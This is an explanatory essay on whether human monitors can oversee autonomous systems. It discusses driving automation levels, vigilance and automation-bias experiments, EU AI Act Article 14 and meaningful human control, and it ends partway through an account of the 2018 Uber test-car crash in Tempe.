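# Human monitoring of autonomous systems' perception as a form of oversight

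## What a human monitoring requirement asks for

In human monitoring of an autonomous system, a machine senses its surroundings, decides and acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Many safety rules depend on this arrangement. A car with driver assistance may steer itself along a motorway provided that the driver keeps supervising it, and a company testing a driverless taxi may have to employ a safety operator to sit in the front seat and intervene when necessary. Such a rule is a *monitoring condition*, which allows the system to operate only if a person watches it and can intervene. Aviation, rail and shipping developed under a *direct-control requirement*, which means that a qualified person conducts the operation and is responsible for it, whatever automation assists them. The two can look alike because both put a human in front of the controls. Whether a monitoring condition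 gives real oversight depends heavily on what the watcher can see and how much time remains once something has gone wrong.

### From sensor data to action

An automated car collects raw data many times a second from cameras, radar and often lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Software picks out the objects that matter for driving, classifies each one (as a "pedestrian" or "truck", for example), and estimates its position and speed. It then predicts where each object will be over the next few seconds, compares possible paths, and sends the chosen one to the steering, throttle and brakes. *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Delft, calls these stages perception, prediction, evaluation and control.

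Each stage works from the output of the stage before it, so an early mistake affects later stages. An *omission* is an object that is present but that the system does not perceive. The object is missing from the system's list of objects, so the software plans a path through the space it occupies. In a *misclassification*, the system perceives the object but takes it for something else, which can make its prediction wrong too. If the software takes a cyclist for a parked car, it expects the cyclist to stay put. The system can also make a bad decision when its perception is correct. *Automated Vehicles*, a white paper by Calvert, Johnsen and George on keeping humans in control, mentions automated vehicles that stop in the middle of a highway, which can happen even when the system has perceived every object correctly.

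It is not always clear whether an error is an omission or a misclassification. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe a fatal 2016 crash in which a car in autonomous mode mistook a large white truck for part of the sky. They call this a misclassification. But sky is not an obstacle, so the planning software treated the truck as absent, and anyone reading the car's list of objects would have seen an omission.

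A system can warn about problems it can measure, such as a dead camera or a low confidence score. It cannot warn about an object it has missed altogether, because it has no detection to be uncertain about. Wrong or degraded perception without a warning is a *silent failure*, and it can go unnoticed for a long time while results are good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell the case of an image classifier that separated photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but had learned to do so by detecting snow in the background. Someone checking its answers would have found no mistakes until it was given a photograph of a husky in snow.

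### What the person is there to do

"Human oversight" covers four different jobs, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

Someone *operating* a machine causes its movements, so it does not work without them. When someone is *approving each action*, the machine proposes an action and waits for their approval before acting. Some participants in the debate over autonomous weapons want a human decision like this shortly before every attack, while others think it is enough for a commander to have followed proper targeting procedures beforehand. When someone is *watching with power to intervene*, the machine acts unless they intervene. Someone *on call* may attend to something else until the machine alerts them.

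Having a human on call works when the system can detect that it needs help, but a car that has failed to detect a pedestrian will not request any. In an example from Calvert and his co-authors, a car stuck behind double-parked vehicles will not cross a solid line until a traffic management centre gives permission.

The usual scale for describing automation in road vehicles is J3016, from the engineering body SAE International. Under the 2018 edition, the human counts as driving and must supervise constantly up to Level 2, but does not count as driving from Level 3 upwards (summarised in Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues, 2022, *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*).

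| Level | What the vehicle does | What the person in the driver's seat must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help at most | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Do the rest of the driving and supervise |
| 2 (driver assistance) | Steers and controls speed | Supervise throughout and intervene as needed |
| 3 | Drives under set conditions | Take over when the system asks |
| 4 (automated driving) | Drives within set limits and must reach a safe state without human help | Nothing, within those limits |
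| 5 | Drives wherever a human driver could | Nothing |

The scale classifies people's duties but doesn't measure how well they perform them. At Level 2 the person is legally a driver but spends most of the journey watching. At Level 3 they must be ready to take over when prompted. Even specialists blur this distinction. *A lack of meaningful human control for automated vehicles* (2025), which reports on an expert workshop, describes the Level 3 driver as someone who must stay vigilant at all times, which is the Level 2 duty. The level also doesn't determine who is watching. A company may test a car designed for Level 4, where no human monitoring is needed, with a safety operator on board who has the job of a Level 2 driver.

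### Seeing the road, or seeing the report

A monitor may have an *independent view*, meaning they see the scene by eye or in raw sensor data, without the machine's interpretation. Or they may have only the *machine's report*, meaning what the system displays or announces about what it has perceived.

If a car fails to detect a pedestrian crossing the street, its list of objects, and therefore its display, is the same as it would be on an otherwise identical street without her. A monitor who sees only the display has no basis for acting differently in the two cases. They can brake for her only if they also brake for every empty street that produces the same picture. More training or alertness will not help, because the information is not on the display.

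Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make this more exact using Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. On that account, a true belief is knowledge only if the person would not hold it if it were false and would hold it if it were true. They apply this test to an officer whose system reports whether children are present at a target. The monitor's belief that the road is clear fails the test even on days when the road is clear, because the monitor would still believe it if an unseen pedestrian were there.

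Other errors are easier to notice on the display than omissions. A misclassified object still appears there, and the monitor may wonder why a "truck" is moving along the pavement at walking pace. A bad decision can show up as a planned path that runs through an object the system has correctly drawn. A monitor may also suspect an omission from outside knowledge, such as a radio call or the time a nearby school lets out, but then they are no longer relying on the system's report alone.

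Raw sensor data also has limits. If glare blinds the camera, a person watching its feed cannot see the road either, but they can see that the image is useless. A display showing an empty road would hide the problem. It is probably best for a monitor to have both a view of the road and a display of what the car has detected. A monitor who sees a pedestrian through the windscreen but not on the display has found the omission before the car does anything wrong. With only the windscreen, they would have to infer it from the car's failure to slow down.

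### The odds of a catch

Seeing the problem is one link in a chain. To prevent harm the monitor has to be attending at the right moment, notice that something is off, judge that it calls for action, and act while action still helps:

P(catch) = P(attending) × P(noticing, if attending) × P(judging that action is needed, if noticed) × P(acting in time, if judged)

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so the multiplication holds without assuming that the steps are independent. As an illustration, a monitor who attends 80% of the time, notices 70% of the failures that occur while they attend, judges 80% of those correctly and then acts in time in 70% of cases catches 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.31 of all failures. More than two-thirds of failures get through, even though none of the four figures is below 70%. Perfect attention would raise the result only to 0.39. If all four factors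 were equal, each would have to be about 0.97 for the monitor to catch nine failures in ten. If the monitor has only the machine's report and the failure is an omission, the report cannot help them notice it, so the product is zero however attentive they are.

An ordinary driver who sees a pedestrian brakes, but a driver supervising an automated car must first judge whether the car has detected the pedestrian. This is difficult because, for a second or so, a car that is about to brake late looks just like a car that is not going to brake. Waiting to find out uses up the *time budget*, the time between the first sign of a failure and the last moment at which action still helps. A driver who intervenes every time avoids the wait, but is then operating the car rather than supervising it.

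At 45 mph a car covers 20.1 metres a second, so it travels about 50 metres during a 2.5-second delay before braking. Suppose the pedestrian is 60 metres ahead and the car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road. A driver who reacts in one second stops after about 49 metres, but one who takes 2.5 seconds is still going roughly 37 mph when the car reaches the pedestrian.

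### Why the leftover task is a hard one

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying difficulty in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about process plants and aircraft cockpits. She argued that designers automate partly because they regard the human operator as unreliable, yet they leave the operator whatever they don't know how to automate. This is mainly checking that the automatic system works properly and taking over when it doesn't.

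People are bad at both monitoring an automated process and taking over from it. Experiments since the 1940s have found that attention declines during long watches in which little happens. Taking over requires manual skill and an up-to-date understanding of the situation. An operator who seldom handles the controls loses the skill and has to work out quickly what is happening, typically in unusual conditions that the automation could not handle. Bainbridge noticed a further problem that applies directly to monitoring perception. If a computer does a task because it can weigh more information, faster, than a person can, then no person can check its decisions in real time by redoing them. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge also concluded that the systems that fail least often may need the most spending on operator training, because their operators get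 so little practice in ordinary work.

A person with a clear view of a slow process and plenty of time may still catch a great deal by watching. But her argument means that a regulator cannot assume that a good driver or pilot will also be good at monitoring. In a focus group that Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and their co-authors report, 11 Dutch driving examiners urged that monitoring should not become a key part of driving. They doubted that driver training could fix the problem, since monitoring needs extensive practice and personal characteristics that not everyone has.

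### A legal standard: Article 14

The European Union's AI Act contains the best-known general attempt to say in law what oversight must consist of. It applies to "high-risk" systems, broadly those used in sensitive fields such as employment or biometrics and those that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. The consolidated text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, obliges the provider to supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, "as appropriate and proportionate":

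- (a) understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so as to detect and address anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output, which the Act calls automation bias;
- (c) interpret that output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

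For remote biometric identification, the article also requires approval of each action. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

The list covers noticing, judging and the means of acting from the chain of probabilities, but it includes little on attending or on time. Point (e) guarantees a button, but a button is of limited use when the monitor has only two seconds to act at 45 mph. Point (a) covers detecting anomalies, and one could argue that a monitor who cannot detect omissions lacks the ability it requires, but the article does not expressly require an independent view. It also sets no detection rate, so a provider could plausibly give an overseer every listed ability even if the overseer catches very little in practice.

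Technical standards may eventually fill in some of this, but they are late. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, give that delay as one reason for amending the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules, including Article 14, now apply from 2 December 2027 for the sensitive fields in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The later date covers products in Section A of Annex I, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

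Cars, trains and ships' equipment are in Section B. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only a few provisions of the amended Act apply to these products, and Article 14 is not one of them. Article 14 can still affect vehicles indirectly. The original wording of Article 104, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 104 AI Act*, requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes rules on AI safety components for two- and three-wheelers. Article 14 is therefore a useful standard for assessing a supervised car, but it does not bind the carmaker directly.

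### A philosophical standard: meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it won wide support before anyone had defined it precisely. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven set out to define it. They argue that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, because a person can be present and still lack the information, options or understanding to influence what matters. They propose two necessary conditions instead.

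*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the human reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts that bear on them. The system includes the people and interfaces as well as the machine. A car whose perception misses a pedestrian is not responding to the reason everyone has for not hitting her. A human monitor can make the system respond to that reason, but only if the monitor can see her.

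*Tracing* requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them to account for what it does. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which nobody understands both. The programmers know the machine's limits but assume that the commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. A monitoring requirement can fail in the same way when safety operators or car owners are in the commanders' position, and the person who knew least then gets the blame.

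Measuring any of this is difficult. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and their colleagues present a table that scores every person involved, on a six-point scale, for operational control, involvement, understanding of the system and awareness of responsibility. It takes the best score anyone achieves on each aspect, and the lowest of those four is the result. This seems to bring back the original problem, because an engineer with top marks for understanding and a driver with top marks for responsibility would together produce an excellent score, although neither of them satisfies the condition. Using driving-simulator data, Suryana found that records of behaviour capture some aspects of tracking but that tracing cannot be inferred from behaviour alone. For example, we cannot tell from a log of hands on the wheel whether the driver knew what the car was liable to miss.

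Ordinary supervised driving does poorly by this standard. The 11 invited experts at the 2025 workshop agreed that drivers' control at Levels 2 and 3 is often not meaningful, because drivers misunderstand their role and trust the system too much. This is the consensus of one small group rather than a measurement, though it fits what Bainbridge would have predicted.

In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account, a human monitor is neither sufficient for meaningful human control nor always necessary. They suggest that a vehicle unable to deal safely with cyclists and pedestrians could remain under such control if road designers gave it a separate lane. Article 14 is less flexible because it requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system for as long as it is in use.

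## Experiments on people who watch automation

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied how long an airborne radar operator could usefully keep watch. *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes the test Mackworth devised. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white surface in equal steps, one each second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, and participants had to report each skip. Skips made up only about 1% of the movements, and participants had nothing else to interpret.

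Detection fell sharply after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest of a two-hour session. This decline in detecting rare signals as a watch goes on is called the *vigilance decrement*. People who rested for half an hour after their first 30 minutes recovered completely. Mackworth also tried two ways of keeping people alert. One group waited for a telephone call while they watched. They did worse overall, but their detection rose steeply when the only message, which came after an hour, urged them to try harder. Another group had a second display showing an aircraft and were warned to expect more signals once it entered a danger zone. The warning had no effect.

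### Forty minutes in a simulated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, looked for the same decline in drivers. Their participants sat in a simulated automated car for 40 minutes and watched for hazards on the road. As the drive went on, their detection rate dropped steeply and their reactions slowed. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful.

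Greenlee then led a follow-up that used nearly the same procedure with 60 licensed drivers, mostly students. The car steered itself at 60 mph along a foggy rural road, passing other cars that waited at junctions and were each visible for about a third of a second. Most had stopped safely, but roughly one in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the participant's lane, and participants had to press a button on the steering wheel when they saw one. Detection fell between the first ten minutes and the second, then levelled off. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee said that drivers must stay alert and be ready to take over, but that his research showed they fail to do so and get worse over time.

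The follow-up also tested whether the decline happens because people have too little to do or because sustained attention tires them. The experimenters showed half of the participants a car every two seconds instead of every four, and made the side of the road unpredictable for half. If boredom were the cause, these changes should have improved detection. Both lowered it, which favours the view that monitoring exhausts people. Giving a bored monitor more things to watch may therefore make the problem worse.

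No real driver has to judge a 38-centimetre intrusion in a third of a second, up to 30 times a minute. The task is closer to Mackworth's clock than to supervising a car on a motorway. The results show that the decrement also occurs with a road scene, but its size here is probably a poor guide to ordinary journeys.

### The rarity effect

Rare targets, as well as long watches, can make people miss things. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) found that people searching images miss a larger share of targets when targets seldom appear. This *rarity effect* matters for people looking for weapons in luggage or tumours in mammograms, and should also matter for those watching a car that almost always works.

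Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics of such tasks, shows how rarity can have this effect without any change in eyesight. Suppose each view of the road gives the watcher an impression of danger, which we can treat as a number. Safe views give an average of 0 and dangerous ones an average of d′, and both vary around their average with a standard deviation of 1. The watcher raises the alarm when the number exceeds some threshold. If a share p of views is dangerous, the threshold that produces the fewest errors in total is:

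threshold = d′/2 + ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

If d′ = 2 and half of all views are dangerous, the threshold that minimizes errors is 1, and the watcher catches 84% of dangers while raising a false alarm on 16% of safe views. If only one view in 20 is dangerous, that threshold rises to about 2.47. False alarms fall below 1%, but the watcher now catches only 32% of dangers. The watcher makes mistakes on about 4% of views, compared with 16% at the lower threshold. Safety calls for a lower threshold, because a missed pedestrian is far worse than needless braking, but a watcher who acts on weak impressions will brake on many clear roads.

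In Greenlee's follow-up, false alarms fell along with detections. Both would fall if participants became more reluctant to press the button, so part of the decline in detections may come from that reluctance rather than from failing attention.

Experiments almost always present targets more often than monitors encounter them in practice, because realistic rates would require enormous samples. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening*, used equal numbers of cancers and healthy cases to examine how high prevalence affects radiologists. A driver supervising a good system may go weeks without a failure that matters. For this reason alone, laboratory detection rates are likely to overestimate those in practice.

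### Less checking of a machine that works

*Automation complacency* is reduced checking of a system because it has usually been right. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence of its effects on performance. Forty people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for the others.

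After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people monitoring one with variable reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and variations in reliability made no difference. This suggests that complacency is partly a way of dividing attention. Someone with three tasks spends less time on the one that seems to need the least help, which is reasonable as long as the automation keeps working.

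Greenlee's participants also had nothing to do except monitor, yet they got worse. The signals probably explain much of the difference, since a car visible for a third of a second is easy to miss. If so, removing other tasks would protect a monitor against complacency but not against the vigilance decrement.

The kind of error a system makes also affects how closely people watch it. In *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020), 48 people drove through a simulated suburb in a car with automatic emergency braking, which they had to monitor for failures. For each participant, the braking system either missed some hazards, gave false alarms or worked perfectly. It later failed in a way that could have been fatal. Drivers whose system was biased towards misses were more vigilant and coped better with the dangerous failure. More automation made drivers' performance worse whichever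 way the system was biased.

A more reliable braking system can be safer overall even if the driver monitoring it contributes almost nothing, so complacency is not in itself a reason to sell worse brakes. If a system misses a share m of hazards and the driver catches a share c of those, then m × (1 − c) of all hazards get past both. With a system that misses one hazard in 100 and an alert driver who catches 80% of the misses, two hazards in 1,000 get through. With a system that misses one in 1,000, only one in 1,000 gets through even if the driver is asleep. Complacency can cancel a small improvement in the system, but it can cancel a tenfold improvement only if the driver was previously catching more than 90% of the misses.

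### Not looking, not noticing, not acting

A human monitor can fail by looking elsewhere, by looking at a hazard without noticing it, or by noticing it but not acting in time. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) provides the best evidence for telling these failures apart. In the experiment, 106 Volvo employees sat behind the wheel of a real car on a test track. The car drove itself almost faultlessly for 30 minutes, following a lead vehicle at up to 70 km/h. Then the lead vehicle swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a filled garbage bag. The driver had about three seconds before reaching it, although it had also been briefly visible in a bend about 14 seconds ahead.

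| Drivers | Preparation | Reminders during the drive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Short general instructions | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers also steered |
| 16 | Two-page manual | To watch the road | 5 hit the obstacle |
| 30 | Classroom training | To watch the road | 7 hit the obstacle |
| 30 | Classroom training | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 hit the obstacle |

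The main problem among the 30 drivers without reminders was failing to watch the road. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at a stretch. One gazed at the middle of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The researchers had told the drivers to supervise the car, but had also described it as able to drive itself for the whole route. *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information* similarly reports that, in earlier research on hands-off Level 2 driving, drivers' gaze wandered more and they glanced less often at safety-critical areas.

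Reminders largely prevented long glances away. With a warning for such glances, none of the 16 drivers in the second experiment looked away for more than eight seconds. But 21 of the 76 drivers who received reminders (28%) still hit the obstacle.

Ten of the 21 drivers said afterwards that they had not noticed the obstacle until the lead vehicle swerved, although they had been looking towards it when it was visible in the bend. The surprise of the crash may have made their memories unreliable, but the video makes simple distraction an unlikely explanation.

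Others were *noticing without acting*. Of the 16 who crashed after classroom training, 11 realised too late that they needed to intervene, while three said they had realised early. One driver in the second experiment had been about to steer around the bag but held back, expecting the car to do it. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 out of 7 on average, against 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. The ratings came after the event, so some drivers may have been explaining their inaction to themselves. Still, their accounts match the difficulty described earlier of telling in time whether the car would brake.

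Seven of the nine drivers who crashed despite reminders to hold the wheel had their hands on it. Glances away from the road still mattered, although the finding is sometimes reduced to the claim that drivers crash with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. In the last five seconds, 38% of those who crashed after training looked away at least once, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. Watching the road seems to help a good deal without being enough. The difference between seven and nine crashes is too small to show whether holding the wheel helps or harms.

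Victor and colleagues had no group that drove manually, so their results don't show how many manual drivers would have hit an obstacle that appeared three seconds ahead. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, compared manual drivers with drivers supervising automation. The supervising drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later and left less time before a collision. The groups showed only one isolated difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard, which the researchers thought might be due to chance, so the delay arose mainly between looking and acting.

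Two studies suggest that earlier inattention matters less than one might expect. In *Relationship Between Driver Eyes-Off-Road Interval and Hazard Detection Performance Under Automated Driving* (2016), Glaser, Llaneras and colleagues gave people visual tasks of different lengths and then showed them a road scene. How long people looked away did not affect how often or how quickly they detected an imminent hazard straight ahead. Louw and colleagues (2016) used fog on the screen and extra tasks to vary how disengaged 75 drivers were in a simulator. Differences in where drivers looked disappeared within a second, and the groups did not differ in crashes.

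In both studies, however, something brought people's attention back to the road. Louw and colleagues asked drivers to attend to the developing event, and Glaser's participants had finished their visual task before the scene appeared. These results are encouraging for a system that can detect when it needs help and alert the driver. But in a silent failure the system gives no alert, so a driver who is looking away has no reason to look back.

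### Radiologists with the evidence in front of them

Drivers can see the road for themselves, but they often have only a few seconds to act on what they see. Radiologists can examine the raw image without having to react within seconds, so they are a useful test of whether people who can check the evidence themselves will correct a machine's mistakes.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for reporting breast images. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

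| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These results are strong evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases that the system had labelled incorrectly. Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow the system when its suggested category was too high.

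The experiment compared correct suggestions with wrong ones, so it does not show how many of the 12 cases the radiologists would have judged correctly without a suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the AI was simulated and that the figures do not transfer directly to practice. A real system would presumably be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, but that would also give radiologists fewer occasions to become suspicious.

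In a smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), both with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it was 19 both times.

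Deep experience can apparently protect against some false findings, but the study had too few readers to overturn the larger fall in the mammography experiment. It also concerned false marks, whereas people worry most about omissions in cars. A reader can check the place that was falsely marked, but has no hint of where to look when the system omits something.

Warning people about the machine may not be enough either. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a narrative review, describes research on chest X-rays in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after learning that the system was unreliable. In an earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that both novices and experts show complacency and automation bias, that practice alone does not overcome complacency, and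 that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They also found the bias in teams, so adding another person does not reliably prevent it.

People given an independent view may not use it. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement by five professional societies, notes that recent studies cast doubt on the hope that humans and AI will catch each other's errors. It also mentions the opposite problem, algorithmic aversion, in which people reject information because it comes from a machine. A monitor who overrides a system too readily can introduce mistakes that the system would not have made.

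### How well do the experiments represent real monitoring?

Most of the driving sessions lasted 30 or 40 minutes, while a commuter may use the same system for years. Long use could make monitoring better or worse. Owners may learn that their car handles a certain junction badly and take over before reaching it. But months of smooth driving can also build far more trust than half an hour on a test track, and serious failures will be much rarer than in the experiments. I expect familiarity to help most with failures that recur and least with new ones, but these experiments are too short to confirm this.

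The failures were also staged. People in an experiment expect something to happen, which should make them more alert than usual, but they know that nobody is likely to let them get hurt. Some of the drivers who hit the garbage bag said that they were in a controlled test and that a collision would probably not have been dangerous. The Volvo drivers had test leaders in the car and no other traffic around them. These conditions could have made crashes more common than they would be on real roads, and Victor and colleagues caution that they cannot say how closely the results match real driving.

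A third objection is that the participants had little training. Greenlee's follow-up used students, and the Volvo study excluded professional test drivers. A company can select and train safety operators more carefully, so the 28% crash rate shouldn't be applied to them. The sample was also small. With 21 crashes among 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 19% to 39%. But lack of training doesn't easily explain all the evidence. The radiologists were doing a version of their own job, and even the most experienced followed many wrong suggestions.

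These objections leave the exact failure rates very uncertain, but they cast much less doubt on the repeated finding that a watcher's performance depends on time, what the machine has done before and what the watcher expects it to do next.

### What helps

Rest breaks have some of the clearest support. In Mackworth's clock test, a half-hour break fully restored detection, which is a good argument for rotating monitors but doesn't show how long each turn should be. Performance held up for about half an hour in that test, but detection in Greenlee's follow-up had already fallen in the second ten minutes. A harder watching task probably needs shorter turns.

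Another approach is to return manual control to people from time to time. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* treats this as a well-established way to prevent complacency. *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* (2019), a research survey, describes a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy in which people monitored better after a period of manual control. When Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) switched between manual and automatic control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, shorter cycles improved performance but increased workload. In a driving simulator, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers controlled the car better when it handed over control on a fixed schedule than when the handover depended on how long they had looked away. A predictable handover gives drivers time to prepare, which a real failure does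 not.

Practice failures are meant to make rare events less rare. In clock tests during the late 1950s and 1960s, artificial signals reduced the vigilance decrement if they resembled the real ones, but had no effect if they looked very different. The second experiment in the Volvo study is a rough modern parallel. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers did not steer back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the garbage bag. Either the first failure had not prepared the group for a different kind, or their trust had already returned. An employer would probably need to insert realistic omissions to test whether monitors catch them, but doing this on a public road would create the danger that the monitor is there to prevent.

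Varying the machine's reliability worked in the 1993 flight simulation, but it has a similar drawback, since drivers wouldn't want a car that becomes less reliable every ten minutes to keep them attentive. The survey describes a milder idea from the designer Donald Norman, who suggested making a car appear less capable than it is to encourage people to stay involved. This might work for a while, but drivers could discover that the car doesn't need their help.

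Reminders and training address different parts of the problem. Reminders kept the Volvo drivers' eyes on the road, and warnings kept their hands on the wheel. The 30-minute class covered obstacles that the car could not detect and included a video in which the driver had to brake or steer around one. Even so, 16 of the 60 drivers who took the class crashed. Half an hour of faultless driving by the car may have influenced some of them more than the class did.

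Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver has to lead and share control. Fewer than about 5% of the studies in the survey recommended avoiding the supervisory role altogether. Mulder, Abbink and Boer (2012) tested shared control in a simulator, where the steering wheel gently pushed towards the suggested path while the driver continued to steer. Safety improved and steering became steadier.

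## The Uber test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was the first person to die in a collision with an autonomous test vehicle. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was alone in the car. She had completed at least three weeks of training and had covered the same route in autonomous mode 73 times, so a common objection to the driving experiments, that the participants lacked training, does not apply to her.

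The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates the causes of transport accidents without assigning legal fault. The report treats the car as Level 4 in intent, because Uber wanted it to drive mapped routes without human help. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* calls it Level 3. In practice, Vasquez had the duty of a Level 2 driver.

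### The last six seconds

The car carried lidar, radar and cameras. Its radar picked up Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Standing still |
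| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between standing still and travelling along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to pass on the right |
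| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the car suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; a warning sounds and the car plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Vasquez starts to steer left |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | – | Vasquez brakes |

Herzberg was on the car's list of objects the whole time, so the failure was a misclassification rather than an omission. It was also a silent failure, with no alert until a fifth of a second before impact. The car had begun to slow slightly, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

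### How the software lost her path

The software predicted where an object would go from its earlier positions and from the usual goal of objects of its type. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally continues along the lane. But when the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to unknown objects, so it assumed they would stay where they were.

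Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded the evidence that she was moving sideways. When a classification lasted for more than a moment, the software began a new history but combined it with the wrong goal, because it assigned a vehicle or bicycle in the left lane the goal of following that lane. Its predictions therefore switched between a stationary object and one travelling alongside the car, neither of which would cross the car's path.

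Judging by the lane widths in the report, Herzberg walked about nine metres in those 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.6 metres a second. Two of her positions, a second apart, would have shown that she was heading for the car's lane. The software could have worked this out without identifying her as a pedestrian, but only if it kept her earlier positions.

The software also could not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from the movement of someone it had continuously classified as a pedestrian. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing this way, and Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for them.

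### A second without braking

When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding Herzberg required harder braking than Uber allowed. The car could slow by at most 7 metres per second squared, and its deceleration could increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. If a hazard required more, the car suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during that second, but the car did not alert the operator when it began.

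If the danger remained afterwards and braking could still prevent the collision, the car braked as hard as its limits allowed. If braking could not prevent the collision, the car sounded a warning and started to slow gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

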